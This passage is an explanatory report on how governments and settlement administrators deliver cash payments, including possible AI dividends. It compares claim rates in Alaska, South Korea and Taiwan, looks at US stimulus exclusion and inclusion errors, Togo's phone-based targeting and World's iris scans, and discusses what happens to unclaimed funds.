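Nearly every reason that persuaded the Treasury to open accounts without a form is a stronger reason to deposit the $1,000 without one, since an empty account is worth little to a child. Connecticut's baby bonds already work this way. The state set aside $3,200 for each child whose birth was covered by Medicaid, with no application from the parents, though the young adults must still claim the money later. The federal deposit will end for children born after 2028 unless Congress renews it, and a new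 law could remove the need for a parent to request it.

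## Application systems that reach almost everyone

The opt-in scheme in the worked example needed about 93% of the people on its list to claim to match the automatic one. Maine's college grant and the settlements with Facebook's users had claim rates far below that. South Korea and Taiwan have both exceeded 93% in national payments that most people had to claim themselves. Alaska has asked its residents to apply for a dividend every year since 1982 and still pays most of them.

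### Alaska's yearly application

Applications for Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend open on 1 January and close on 31 March, and the state usually pays in October. The main requirement is residence. For the 2025 dividend, applicants had to have lived in Alaska for all of 2024 and intend to stay indefinitely, according to KTOO's *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31* (2025). People can apply online, by post or at a state office.

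Alaska received 666,213 dividend applications in 2024 and paid $1,702 to each of 624,489 people, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. That was 84% of the state's 741,147 residents, a lower share than in the past.

| Year | Dividend | Applications as a share of population | People paid as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $827 | 100% | 97% |
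| 2000 | $1,964 | 99% | 93% |
| 2010 | $1,281 | 94% | 90% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 90% | 84% |

These shares understate the delivery rate, because the population includes people who don't qualify. Someone who moved to Alaska in the summer of 2023 could not get the 2024 dividend, and neither could someone on a two-year posting who meant to go home afterwards. The department doesn't give a count of eligible residents. If 5% of the population didn't qualify, the 2024 delivery rate would be 89%, and if 10% didn't, it would be 94%. The long decline could mean that fewer residents qualify or that more of those who qualify don't apply, and the yearly totals don't distinguish between the two.

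Of the roughly 117,000 residents who did not receive a dividend in 2024, about 75,000 seem never to have applied. The other 42,000 or so correspond to applications that the state did not pay. Not all of these were refusals, since the number of applications received includes duplicates and withdrawals, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2023 PFD Annual Report*.

Alaska does refuse people for being a day late. A state appeal record describes a Ms. T., who took her 2024 application to the post office on Saturday 30 March but arrived too late to get it postmarked. The post office was closed on Sunday, the deadline, so the application was postmarked Monday 1 April. Seven months later the dividend office told her it had denied the application. A payer needs some deadline before it can close its books, but Alaska's payment was still six months away when her application arrived.

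### South Korea's consumption coupons

In July 2025 South Korea began giving its people "consumption coupons", spending credit meant to help local businesses. Everyone could get at least 150,000 won, about $110, whatever their income or assets, as Im (2025) reported in *South Korea kicks off US$10 billion coupon programme to spur spending*. People applied online or in person, and the government issued the credit the next day. Most early applicants had it added to a credit or debit card.

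By noon on the first day, 4.2 million people had applied for the coupons, more than nine in ten of them online, according to Financial News' *First Day of Application for Livelihood Recovery Consumption Coupons* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *90 Percent of Public Apply for Consumption Coupon... 8.2371 Trillion Won Distributed* reported that 90% of eligible people had applied after 11 days. When applications closed on 12 September, after just under eight weeks, the total was 50.08 million of about 50.61 million eligible people, or 99%.

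To reach the last few percent, local governments sent staff to the homes of elderly, disabled and other people who might struggle to apply. These visits produced about 402,000 applications, according to Asia Business Daily. That is only 0.8% of everyone eligible, but it is large compared with the 530,000 or so who never applied. If none of the people visited would have applied otherwise, the visits cut the number of people missed by more than 40%.

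A second round, from 22 September to 31 October, offered 100,000 won to a smaller group of 45.67 million people. According to Asia Business Daily's *97.5% Apply for Second Round of Consumer Coupons... 4.45 Trillion Won Distributed*, 97.5% of them applied, so about 1.1 million people missed out, twice as many as in the first round. The sum was smaller, the application period was two weeks shorter, and people could no longer assume they qualified. Any of these changes could explain the increase.

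Both percentages are based on applications, so they include people who let their coupons expire at the end of November. The share who got the benefit must be somewhat lower.

### Taiwan's NT$10,000

Taiwan offered 10,000 Taiwan dollars (NT$), about $320, to each citizen, foreign permanent resident, and foreign spouse with a residence permit. Claims opened on 5 November 2025 and closed on 30 April 2026. By then 23,362,570 people had received the money, 99.14% of the estimated 23.56 million eligible (Tseng 2026, *Over 23.36 Million People Received Cash Handout*). A 2023 payment of NT$6,000 reached 99.56%.

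Taiwan's government offered several ways to collect the money. Focus Taiwan's *Everything you need to know about how to get NT$10,000 cash handout* (2025) describes what each one required.

| Method | People paid | Share | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer after registering | 9.03 million | 38.7% | Enter identity, health card and bank account numbers on a website |
| Cash machine | 6.33 million | 27.1% | Use a bank card and enter identity and health card numbers |
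| Direct deposit | 4.58 million | 19.6% | Nothing |
| Post office | 3.37 million | 14.4% | Show identity documents at the counter |
| Local or prison list | 0.06 million | 0.2% | Register at a police station in a remote area, or be in prison |

The scheme was therefore partly automatic. The government deposited money directly for people on public pensions and welfare allowances, whose bank details it already had. These people are generally among the least likely to manage an online claim, so many of those who would have found claiming hardest did not have to.

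However, that can't account for the high total. About 200,000 people were still unpaid at the end. Even if all of them had been required to claim, 18.7 million of the 18.9 million people who had to claim did so, or 99%.

According to FWA (2025), people without a phone or a bank card could get cash over the counter at 1,292 post offices, and could send someone else with their documents. In three remote townships, residents could register at a police station.

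The long claim period also helped. AI News' *NT$10,000 Universal Cash Payment Deadline April 30th* (2026) reports that at the end of March, after almost five months, about 400,000 people had not claimed and about 30,000 transfers had failed. Recipients of failed transfers often had to register again or collect in person. About half of the 400,000 got their money in the final month. Taiwan might have missed many more people with an eight-week period like South Korea's, although a closer deadline might also have led people to claim sooner.

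### Where Taiwan's money came from

Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang proposed the payment, and the cabinet at first rejected it, saying it would require borrowing. The cabinet reversed itself in August 2025 and dropped a plan to exclude wealthy households, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The NT$236 billion for the handouts was part of a special budget of NT$550 billion. Taiwan News reported that NT$444.4 billion of the budget would come from surplus revenue and NT$105.6 billion from borrowing. The government presented the payment as help with American tariffs and inflation, not as a share of the gains from AI.

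Taiwan's government presents its next universal cash payment very differently from the last. In August 2026 President Lai Ching-te added NT$235.7 billion to the 2027 budget to give everyone another NT$10,000, so that the "AI dividend can be shared by all". Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026) reports that the economy grew by 14.15% in the first half of the year, which Lai attributed largely to world demand for AI and the chips and equipment Taiwan makes for it. The government had raised its revenue forecast and said it could make the payment with effectively no new borrowing. Lai said that many people work outside the technology sector and had not felt the growth equally.

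Nobody has received the NT$10,000 payment yet. In November the legislature passed a rival act that would pay NT$20,000 per person, and on 4 December Premier Cho Jung-tai refused to countersign it. 許 (2026), in *立院三讀通過普發2萬特別條例 卓榮泰決定不予副署 政院提三大理由*, reports that the cabinet objected partly because the act would cost more than NT$470 billion when only NT$85.7 billion of surplus was available. The NT$10,000 payment is still in the budget, and the cabinet says it can pay before the Lunar New Year if the legislature finishes its review by 5 January.

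Taiwan's politicians are arguing about the size of an AI dividend, and hardly at all about how to deliver it, because the government has made the same kind of payment twice in three years. The Ministry of Digital Affairs intends to turn the system it built for the last payment into a shared platform for government payments, according to its *“Cash for Everyone” Universal Cash Handout*.

### Why so many people applied

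| | Alaska, 2024 | South Korea, first round | South Korea, second round | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,702 | At least 150,000 won | 100,000 won | NT$10,000 |
| Measured against | Whole population | Eligible people | Eligible people | Estimated eligible people |
| Share reached | 84% paid | 99% applied | 97.5% applied | 99% paid |
| Time allowed | Three months | Just under eight weeks | Just under six weeks | Nearly six months |
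| Main step | Application with a residence test | Online or in-person application | Online or in-person application | Registration, cash machine or post office, unless paid automatically |

Consumer settlements had a median claim rate of 9%, and the Facebook privacy settlement reached 6% to 7% of its class. The gap between these rates and those of the three governments is so large that it probably has several causes, and the governments differ from a settlement administrator in many ways.

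Payment size doesn't seem to be the main reason these systems reach more people than settlements do. It hardly affected claim rates in settlements, and South Korea's second round drew 97.5% with about $70, roughly what a typical settlement pays a claimant. Alaska gives a cleaner comparison, because the same people apply under much the same rules while the dividend changes. They apply before they know the amount, as KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) noted in January, so the previous year's dividend is their best guide. Applications rose by about 1% after the record $3,284 payment in 2022 and by 0.2% after the $992 payment in 2020. Over this range the amount made almost no difference, though a payment of a few dollars might still put people off.

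The payments were also widely known. Everybody in Taiwan could expect the same sum at the same time, so a person who missed the news would hear about it from a relative, a colleague or a bank. Most members of a class-action settlement don't know anyone else in the class, and they learn about the case from an email that looks like advertising. Taiwan's government did not send individual notices. It directed everyone to a single official website and warned that it would never text or email them about the money, so people could easily recognize any such message as fraud. The digital ministry had registered 110 similar web addresses in advance so that fraudsters could not use them.

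The effect of a payment's fame is hard to separate from that of universal eligibility, however. When a payment goes to everyone, nobody has to work out whether they qualify, which many Californians misjudged when they received their tax credit letters. Facebook users who saw a notice of the privacy settlement still had to decide whether it applied to them and whether it was real. People may also trust a payment from their own government more than one from a court administrator, and none of these cases varied the payer while keeping the rest the same.

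### What the application is for

South Korea and Taiwan already knew who was eligible. Taiwan combined its household, immigration, health insurance and birth records into one list, and a claimant only had to match an entry on it. The government mainly lacked a way to get money to each person, and the claim supplied it. Alaska has to ask each applicant about residence and intentions, because no record shows whether somebody plans to stay. Alaska's lower share is probably due partly to this difference and partly to the ineligible people in its denominator.

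A good list also makes a short claim safe, because without one the payer has to ask for receipts or sworn statements, or accept more false claims. In 2023 a woman registering her child for Taiwan's earlier payment told the public broadcaster, 公視新聞, that she had finished within ten minutes on her phone while travelling. By contrast, the American non-filers who ignored California's messages would have had to file a tax return to claim.

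A short form and a good list are not enough to reach almost everyone. Only about 22% of Facebook's Illinois users claimed, and parents had signed up only about a tenth of eligible children for Trump Accounts before the Treasury dropped the form. The comparison with Trump Accounts is also confounded, because they lock the money away and most of the children were not due the government's $1,000. The contrast with Taiwan suggests that people are much more likely to claim when a short claim brings cash they can spend within days.

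### Practice and home visits

Repetition might explain the high shares, since people learn the routine. In South Korea, 78.4% of eligible people applied in the first week of the 2025 coupons, 24 percentage points more than in the first week of a similar payment in 2020 and 10.2 points more than in 2021, according to Financial News' *78.4% of Consumption Coupons Applied in the First Week* (2025). The final share rose only from 98.7% in 2021 to 99% in 2025. Practice or better websites seem to have helped people apply sooner without bringing in many who would otherwise have missed out.

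Alaska's first dividend is stronger evidence that a payment can reach almost everyone without a long history. In 1982 the state paid $1,000 to 470,897 people, slightly more than its estimated population of 464,300. The two counts can't both be exact measures of the same group, but the dividend probably missed few people. The share of the population paid has since fallen, despite forty years of practice. The dividend's advantage over a settlement may come less from repetition than from being the only payment of its kind, whereas a settlement is one of dozens that people have learned to ignore.

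Home visits let a government reach the people who remain after everyone else has applied, including those who will never open the application website, however much it improves. A settlement administrator could not afford visits for a $27 payment, and would not know whom to visit without a register of who has yet to claim. South Korea did not choose whom to visit at random, so the number of applications that would have come in anyway is unknown.

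A national AI dividend could require a claim and still reach nearly everyone on its list if the payer is a government with good records, everyone gets the same amount, and the claim asks for little more than an identity number and somewhere to send the money. A company would have few of these advantages unless a government lent it the list. Requiring a claim still leaves some people out. About 200,000 people in Taiwan and 530,000 in South Korea's first round got nothing, and both governments calculated their percentages from their own lists, which exclude anyone the records had missed.

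## People missing from the lists, and people who claim twice

South Korea and Taiwan could check claims against registers meant to cover the whole population. Most payers don't have such a register, so they use a list made for another purpose. People missing from that list then miss the payment, and people who appear on it more than once may be paid more than once.

| List | Original purpose | Who is missing | Who may appear twice |
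|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | Collecting tax | People who earn too little to file | Children claimed by two parents |
| Social insurance records | Paying pensions and benefits | Many young adults and informal workers | People recorded under two names |
| Bank accounts | Serving customers | Adults without an account | Anyone with two banks |
| Phone numbers | Connecting and billing calls | People who share or lack a phone | Anyone with two SIM cards |
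| Platform users | Running a service | Everyone who never joined | Anyone with two accounts |

### Trading one error for the other

The usual rates for exclusion and inclusion errors divide by different totals:

exclusion error rate = eligible people not paid ÷ all eligible people

inclusion error rate = payments to ineligible people ÷ all payments

A payer can reduce exclusion errors by improving its list, but an identity check that stops fraudulent claims usually also turns away some eligible people. In the invented example below, a million eligible people claim a payment, and fraudsters submit another 100,000 claims.

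| Identity check | Eligible people refused | False claims paid | Exclusion error rate | Inclusion error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Name and number must match a record | 20,000 | 30,000 | 2% | 3.0% |
| The same, plus a live photograph | 80,000 | 5,000 | 8% | 0.5% |

Matching names and numbers stops 70,000 false claims and turns away 20,000 honest people. Adding the photograph stops 25,000 more false claims and turns away another 60,000 honest people. If each payment is $100, the photograph cuts spending by $8.5 million, of which $2.5 million is fraud and $6 million should have gone to eligible people. A payer that reports only the fall in spending makes the photograph look more than three times as useful at stopping fraud as it is.

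The right check depends on how many false claims there are. If there were a million, the photograph would stop 250,000 of them while still causing the same 60,000 refusals, and many payers would think that worthwhile.

### Whom the IRS could pay automatically

The United States made three rounds of payments to individuals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Adults on low and middle incomes could get $1,200, then $600, then $1,400, with extra for children. The payments totaled $931 billion and went to about 165 million people, according to *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

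The IRS sent the first payments two weeks after the law passed. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes the process in *Implementation of Economic Impact Payments* (2021). The IRS used people's 2019 tax returns, or their 2018 returns if it had nothing newer. For people who didn't file, it got names and bank details from the agencies that pay retirement and veterans' benefits.

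Voorheis, Clark and colleagues linked census and tax records in *The Demographics of the Recipients of the First Economic Impact Payment* and found that about 209 million of an estimated 228 million potentially eligible people, or 92%, received the first payment. That is well above the take-up of the Earned Income Tax Credit. More than half of the recipients had the money within a week. Among households that filed no return but were eventually paid, only 2% had the money in the first week, compared with 57% to 69% of filing households, depending on income.

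People under 26 and Hispanic people were overrepresented in the remaining 8%. The rate was 86% for people under 26 and 94% for those over 60. The Census Bureau's *Joint Federal Research Found That More Than 90% of Potentially Eligible Individuals* (2023) gives rates of 94% for non-Hispanic white people and 87% for Hispanic people.

The 92% is an estimate, because nobody had a list of eligible people. Voorheis and colleagues started from everyone with a Social Security number who was old enough and not recorded as dead. They estimated the income of people who filed no return from benefit and wage records, and treated them all as single and childless. Some of the 18 million people who seem to have missed out may therefore not have qualified. The researchers also assumed that every recipient was eligible, which raises the rate slightly. Removing all 4.4 million payments that auditors later questioned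 would lower it by about 0.2 percentage points.

### People who filed no return

Early in the programme, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, estimated that about 12 million people would miss the automatic payments and have to file a form. As many as 9 million of them were in state-run programmes such as food assistance and Medicaid, according to its *Aggressive State Outreach Can Help Reach the 12 Million Non-Filers Eligible* (2020). State agencies therefore had records of most of these people, although the IRS did not have them on its list.

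California Policy Lab's *2.2 Million Low-Income Californians Could Miss Out on $5.7 Billion* (2021) compared benefit and tax records and concluded that one in four low-income Californians in safety-net programmes had probably not been paid automatically. It put the average loss at $3,200 per adult over the three rounds. The same kind of gap in coverage meant that almost no children from households without tax records were signed up for Trump Accounts.

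The IRS offered people who didn't normally file tax returns an online tool for filing a very short one. The tool had accepted about 8.5 million returns when it closed on 21 November 2020. In September the IRS also wrote to roughly nine million of these people, urging them to use it. NBC Chicago reported that the Treasury and the IRS did not plan to analyse the letters' effect until 2021, too late to change the campaign.

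The tool's totals suggest that the letters prompted, at most, roughly one return for every ten sent. People had submitted about 7.6 million returns by 30 September, and around 940,000 came in afterwards. A few people will have replied in the last days of September, but others who filed in October or November had heard about the payment from charities or on the publicity day the IRS organised.

Better evidence comes from *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025), which reports four randomised trials in California in 2021 and 2022 with a combined sample of 542,804. The trials tested messages to low-income people about the pandemic payments and an expanded credit for children. Earlier trials of messages in the state had found no effect, but this time every method raised the share of people filing tax returns: recorded phone calls by 0.14 percentage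 points, text messages by about 0.5 and emails by 1.9.

The new messages may have done better than the earlier ones because some pointed to a simplified form and an average household with children stood to gain more than $3,000. Emails cost only about 15 cents for each extra return. But even the best message changed what at most 2 people in 100 did. Personal help added little, mainly because staff reached few people. They called 12,171 households and spoke to 1,072, and the group assigned to these calls filed no more returns, within the margin of error, than people who were only texted a helpline number.

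By late May 2021, about 10 million potentially eligible people had not received everything they were due from the first two rounds of stimulus payments, according to TIGTA's *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022). Nearly 6.9 million had filed no return. The other 3.1 million had filed one but had not claimed the missing money, although the IRS had the information it needed to pay them. TIGTA recommended that the IRS pay them, but the IRS refused on the grounds that taxpayers are not required to claim the credit.

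### Debit cards in plain envelopes

In May 2020 the IRS posted prepaid debit cards to about 4 million people who would otherwise have received cheques. The cards came in plain envelopes from "Money Network Cardholder Services", a name few recipients would have recognised. Many people told reporters they had thrown the card away or destroyed it. Two years later California used the same contractor for its refund cards.

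Reminder letters worked better than the original mailing. The Treasury put its logo on the envelope, added a note saying the letter was not a bill or an advertisement, and included a picture of the card. In March 2021, after one of these mailings, people activated about 506,000 cards from the second round. That September, 527,443 cards from the first two rounds, worth $484 million, were still inactive.

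An unused card also blocked other ways of getting the money. The IRS recorded the holder as paid, so it rejected claims from 75,395 people who asked for the missing payment on their tax returns. These people had to phone the bank that issued the card, and 72% of them still had not activated it by the end of July. Anyone who did nothing had to wait until the card expired, three years after it was issued, for the IRS to put the payment back on their account. The IRS did so straight away when a cheque was returned or a bank rejected a deposit.

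### Payments to the wrong people

By July 2020 the IRS had sent 4.4 million first-round payments, worth nearly $5.5 billion, to people who appeared to be ineligible. About 2.2 million went to people who had died, and 1.8 million involved dependants, such as students whose parents had claimed them. The 4.4 million payments were under 3% of all those sent. The estimated number of eligible people missed in that round was about four times the number of payments to apparently ineligible people.

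Stopping payments to the dead also caused exclusion errors. In May 2020 the IRS gave the Treasury's payment office a list of people its records showed as dead, and the office blocked 230,086 payments worth $358 million. When a couple had filed jointly, the office blocked the whole payment, even if one spouse was still alive and due a share.

For the third round, TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022) counted 1.2 million questionable payments, worth $1.9 billion, and 644,705 apparently eligible people who had not received payments totaling $1.6 billion. The two amounts are similar, but the unpaid people it counted were already in tax files, in groups such as residents wrongly marked as living in a US territory. People who had never filed a return would add to the exclusion errors.

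Many of the wrong payments went to people who had probably made a mistake on a form. The IRS relied on dependants to tick a box saying that someone else could claim them. Third-round payments went to 364,312 people who had not ticked the box but also appeared on another person's return. Some children were claimed on more than one return, and one child's number appeared on 22 returns. The IRS had a database of such duplicates but did not check it before paying.

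In January 2025 the IRS sent $2.4 billion to 1.2 million people who seemed to have missed the third-round credit, without requiring them to claim it. According to TIGTA's *Recovery Rebate Credit Payments Were Issued to 300,000 Ineligible Taxpayers* (2026), a quarter of the payments went to ineligible people. Three-quarters of these payments went to people who had filed the tax form for non-residents. Staff had listed this group as ineligible, but the IRS did not exclude them from the payment run. Another 68,071 people had already received the money.

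The IRS had recovered only 28,798 of the 300,843 wrong payments by May 2025. Still, about 900,000 eligible people received money without asking, and most of them would probably have lost it when the deadline for claims passed that April. Two checks, on the type of form and on earlier payments, would have prevented 97% of the errors without turning away anyone eligible. Inclusion errors of this kind come from careless use of a list, and a payer can reduce them without making the process harder for recipients.

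### What checking cost honest taxpayers

People who had missed part of the first two payments could claim the rest on their 2020 tax return. If the amount claimed differed from the IRS's calculation, the IRS sent the return to an employee for review and held the whole refund, including any ordinary tax refund, until the review was done. By late May 2021, the IRS had sent 11.2 million returns for review. Staff had reviewed half of them, and in 98.6% of those cases accepted the amount the computer had already calculated.

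The reviews therefore delayed millions of refunds and changed very few results. During the reviews, staff also miscalculated the credit on 167,130 returns. Taxpayers who disagreed had to write or phone, and by March 2022 the IRS was answering only 16.5% of calls from people who asked to speak to a person. The IRS later built a tool to settle many such cases automatically.

Fraud checks also flagged many returns that turned out to be acceptable or were not proven fraudulent. By November 2020 the IRS had flagged 457,325 returns as possible attempts to steal a first-round payment and had found 38,273 of them, about one in twelve, to be fraudulent. Some reviews may not have finished by then. Such checks can still be worthwhile if reviews are quick, but if reviews take months, most of the people kept waiting may have done nothing wrong.

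### Paying people across borders

A global dividend would have no tax office to supply a list of recipients. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identification, many of them children whose births nobody registered. Its dataset, released in 2025, uses a survey for adults and birth registration rates for children, so it shows roughly how many people lack identification but not who they are.

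More adults lack an account than lack an identity document. According to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile money service. About 900 million of them have a mobile phone, which leaves around 400 million with neither an account nor a phone. CGAP's *Banking on Progress* reports another 300 million adults with inactive accounts, who might not notice a payment.

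### Togo's payments by phone

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used phones both to choose recipients and to pay them. Its Novissi programme began during the pandemic with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, then expanded to poorer rural areas. The government had no register of household incomes, so the rural programme worked in four steps.

1. Researchers used satellite images and other data to estimate which areas were poorest, and the government chose 100 of the country's 397 cantons, which are small local districts.
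2. People in those cantons registered by phone, and the government checked their identity against the voter roll.
3. A machine learning model estimated how poor each subscriber was. The researchers had trained it on households whose spending they knew from a survey, so that it could link spending to patterns of phone use.
4. The government sent money to the phones of the people the model ranked poorest.

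The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen person who is not poor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In the rural programme, the phone model scored 0.70, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field. Choosing everyone in the poorest prefectures scored 0.64, and choosing everyone in the poorest cantons, which are smaller districts, scored 0.59.

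The phone model also reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with these geographic methods. These are relative reductions, so if the geographic methods missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss about 40 to 48. Aiken and colleagues, who evaluated the programme in Nature in 2022, also estimated that the phone model made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods using a full register of households would have made, had one existed.

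These scores compare only people whom the method could assess. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) notes that people without access to a mobile phone could not receive a payment. An earlier study in Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), had the same limit. Phone records identified very poor households nearly as accurately as surveys of assets or spending, but only among households that owned a phone.

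Registering took little time, but applicants gave up some privacy. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports that the phone companies' records showed whom a person called or texted, when and for how long, which tower carried the call, and how they used mobile money. A person rejected as too well off would also find the decision hard to contest, because the model relied on patterns in these records instead of a stated income.

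A dividend for everyone would not need to rank people by poverty, so it could leave out the model and the call records. It would still have to pay someone with three SIM cards only once. Togo could use its voter roll for this, but a worldwide payer has no equivalent.

### Automated claims in settlements

Settlement administrators face far more false claims than tax offices do. Western Alliance Bank, which handles settlement payments, reported more than 80 million claims with strong signs of fraud in 2023, about 190 times as many as in 2021. The FTC's finding that administrators approved 86% of claims comes from settlements between 2013 and 2015, before this rise. Software can now fill in thousands of forms an hour with invented or stolen names, and making a form easier for honest people also makes it easier to automate.

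When a fund is split equally, each false claim reduces what honest claimants receive. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 900,000 automated claims share $100 million. Without a filter, each claim pays $100, and $90 million goes to fraud. If a filter stops 99% of the false claims and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones, 99,000 claims remain and each pays about $1,010. Honest claimants together receive about $91 million instead of $10 million, although 10,000 of them get nothing.

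Administrators look for signs that one person is behind many claims, such as a shared internet address, device, bank account or payment app, or a burst of forms sent within seconds. They also compare names and addresses with the class list, and can print a unique code on each notice and ask for it on the form. The code is a strong check, but it shuts out eligible people whose notice went to an old address. Checking for shared internet addresses can also flag honest claims, because families, student halls and libraries send many from one connection. To limit these mistakes, the administrator can ask only suspicious claimants for a document and give them several weeks to reply, although some honest people will miss that message too.

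### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is trying to build a list of unique people from scratch. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, and World's 2023 launch letter mentioned "a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income). A person visits a device called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a numerical code. If the code matches none already stored, the person receives a World ID and, in many countries, can claim a cryptocurrency called WLD.

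World had verified about 12 million people by the spring of 2025. This is a large number for a voluntary scheme that requires an in-person visit, but it is about 0.15% of the world's population.

Checking that someone is new is harder than checking that they are who they say they are, because the system has to compare them with everybody already enrolled. If two different people's codes match by chance with probability f, and the system already holds N codes, then

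chance of wrongly refusing a new person = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the chance that two different people's codes wrongly match is one in 10 billion. With 12 million codes stored, the system would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 800. With 8 billion stored, it would wrongly refuse more than half. To keep wrongful refusals near 1% at that size, the chance of a wrong match would have to be about one in 800 billion. A small trial therefore cannot show that a uniqueness check would work for the whole world.

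Regulators have objected mainly to the data collection itself and to how the company obtains consent. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints that the company gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found that collecting face and iris images was unnecessary, and objected to keeping data for up to ten years. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred the company from paying for scans because payment can distort consent, especially for people who need the money.

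The company replied that the Orb does not keep the images by default, and that the codes are split into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, none of which can read a whole code. It argued that this makes the data anonymous. It also accused the Spanish agency of bypassing European procedures. The company introduced age checks and let people delete their codes, but the Bavarian regulator leading the case for the European Union still ordered it in December 2024 to provide deletion that meets EU law. The company appealed.

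Deleting a person's code defeats the purpose of the system, which then can't recognise them if they return, so they could collect a new member's payment again. The company responded by waiting six months before deleting a code, which slows repeat claims but doesn't prevent them. Brazil's objection is harder to meet, because any dividend that requires an iris scan is a payment for a scan, and poor people would find it hardest to refuse.

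A scan also can't stop someone from selling a verified account afterwards. It does not show age, nationality or residence, so a national scheme would need other records as well. Claimants must travel to an Orb, which many countries do not have, and normally need a smartphone. Of the 1.3 billion adults without a financial account, only 530 million have a smartphone (World Bank, 2025).

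## What happens to money nobody collects

Some money, called the residual, is left over after the last deadline, however good the payer's list and checks are. Taiwan paid 99% of eligible people and still had roughly NT$2 billion left.

Organisers often decide what will happen to unclaimed money before anyone claims, in the same document that sets out the claims process. Anyone who stands to receive that money has a financial interest in how many people claim.

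### Five things to do with a residual

When the payer can take back unclaimed money, each lost letter and half-finished form saves it money. The payer also usually has a say in how the letters and forms are written. In a settlement, the company negotiates them with the lawyers for the class, who have little reason to insist on an easy form if the judge sets their fee by the size of the fund rather than the amount claimed.

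The payer can also divide the unclaimed money among the people who did claim, as the Federal Trade Commission often does with second rounds of refunds. The payer then saves nothing by making claims difficult. Claimants get more when other people don't claim, but they don't control how difficult the forms are.

The money can also go to the state. Unclaimed property laws require a business holding a missing person's money to hand it over to the state, which keeps it until the owner asks for it. *All Plaintiffs v. All Defendants* (Garza, 2011) applied the Texas law to a settlement with oil companies that had more than $10 million left from uncashed cheques, returned cheques and awards too small to send. A trial judge had given the money to a university energy centre, but the appeals court held that the judge could not give away the more than $4 million that belonged to people with last known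 addresses in Texas. The state could invest that money and keep the income, and the owners could collect their shares at any time. The ruling is an uncertain guide even in Texas, because the state's supreme court concluded in 2014 that the money left over from a different settlement was not unclaimed property.

A state that keeps the income from unclaimed money has no financial reason to find the owners quickly. Having the state hold the money also requires a name and an amount for each missing person, so it can't help people the administrator never identified.

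Under the cy pres doctrine, a judge can approve giving unclaimed settlement money to charities. The company that paid the settlement doesn't get this money back, but it may steer the grants towards causes that improve its reputation. The lawyers still collect a fee based on the full fund unless the judge reduces it.

Finally, the fund can keep each person's share until the owner claims it, as Child Trust Funds and unclaimed Trump Accounts do. This is the best outcome for people who missed the first chance to collect. But a manager that charges yearly fees earns more the longer owners stay away, so it has a mild incentive not to look for them.

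### The same fund under each rule

Suppose a $100 million fund is meant for a million people, so an equal share is $100, and 9% of them claim, the median rate in the FTC's study of settlements. Paying the 90,000 claimants $100 each takes $9 million and leaves $91 million. The table leaves out costs. Where there is a cap, no claimant can get more than $300 in total.

| Rule for the $91 million | Each claimant | All claimants | Non-claimants | Payer | Third parties |
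|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it to the payer | $100 | $9m | Nothing | $91m | Nothing |
| Pay it to claimants, no cap | $1,111 | $100m | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pay claimants up to the cap, return the rest | $300 | $27m | Nothing | $73m | Nothing |
| Pay claimants up to the cap, give the rest to charity | $300 | $27m | Nothing | Nothing | $73m |
| Transfer it to the state | $100 | $9m | Up to $91m, if they ask | Nothing | The state gets the income |
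| Give it to charity | $100 | $9m | Nothing | Nothing | $91m |
| Hold it for the owners | $100 | $9m | Up to $91m plus growth, if they appear | Nothing | Nothing |

The fund could also pay claimants up to the cap and keep the remaining $73 million for the people who missed out. If all 910,000 of them eventually claimed, they would get about $80 each.

When unclaimed money goes back to the payer, each extra claimant costs it $100. A clearer form that raised the claim rate from 9% to 20% would cost the payer $11 million. Letting claimants collect up to $300 could give each of them more, but it would also triple the payer's incentive to keep claims low, since the same improvement to the form would then cost $33 million. With that limit, extra claims would keep costing the payer money until a third of the eligible people had claimed and the fund was empty.

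### From charitable trusts to class actions

The name cy pres comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In medieval England, administrators commonly spent a third of a dead person's estate on pious works for the good of the soul, according to *Modernizing Class Action Cy Pres*. If they could not carry out a gift as intended, courts redirected it to something similar, because returning it to the heirs would have lost the benefit to both the public and the soul. Law Journal Newsletters' *The Use of Cy Pres Funds in Class Action Litigation* (2011) describes an 1867 case in which a Massachusetts trust to help abolish slavery took effect after abolition, and the court redirected the money to benefit African Americans.

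Judges later applied the doctrine to class actions, where it fits less well. The Massachusetts donor had chosen to support a cause, and no individual had a right to the money. A company that settles a class action pays to end claims that belong to particular people, most of them alive.

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out an order of preference for handling uncollected money in section 3.07 of its 2010 *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation*. The principles do not bind judges, though several appeals courts have relied on them.

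1. Pay class members directly, if the parties can identify them with reasonable effort and the payments are large enough to be worth sending.
2. If money remains, pay more to the members who took part, unless the amounts are too small or another payment would be impossible or unfair.
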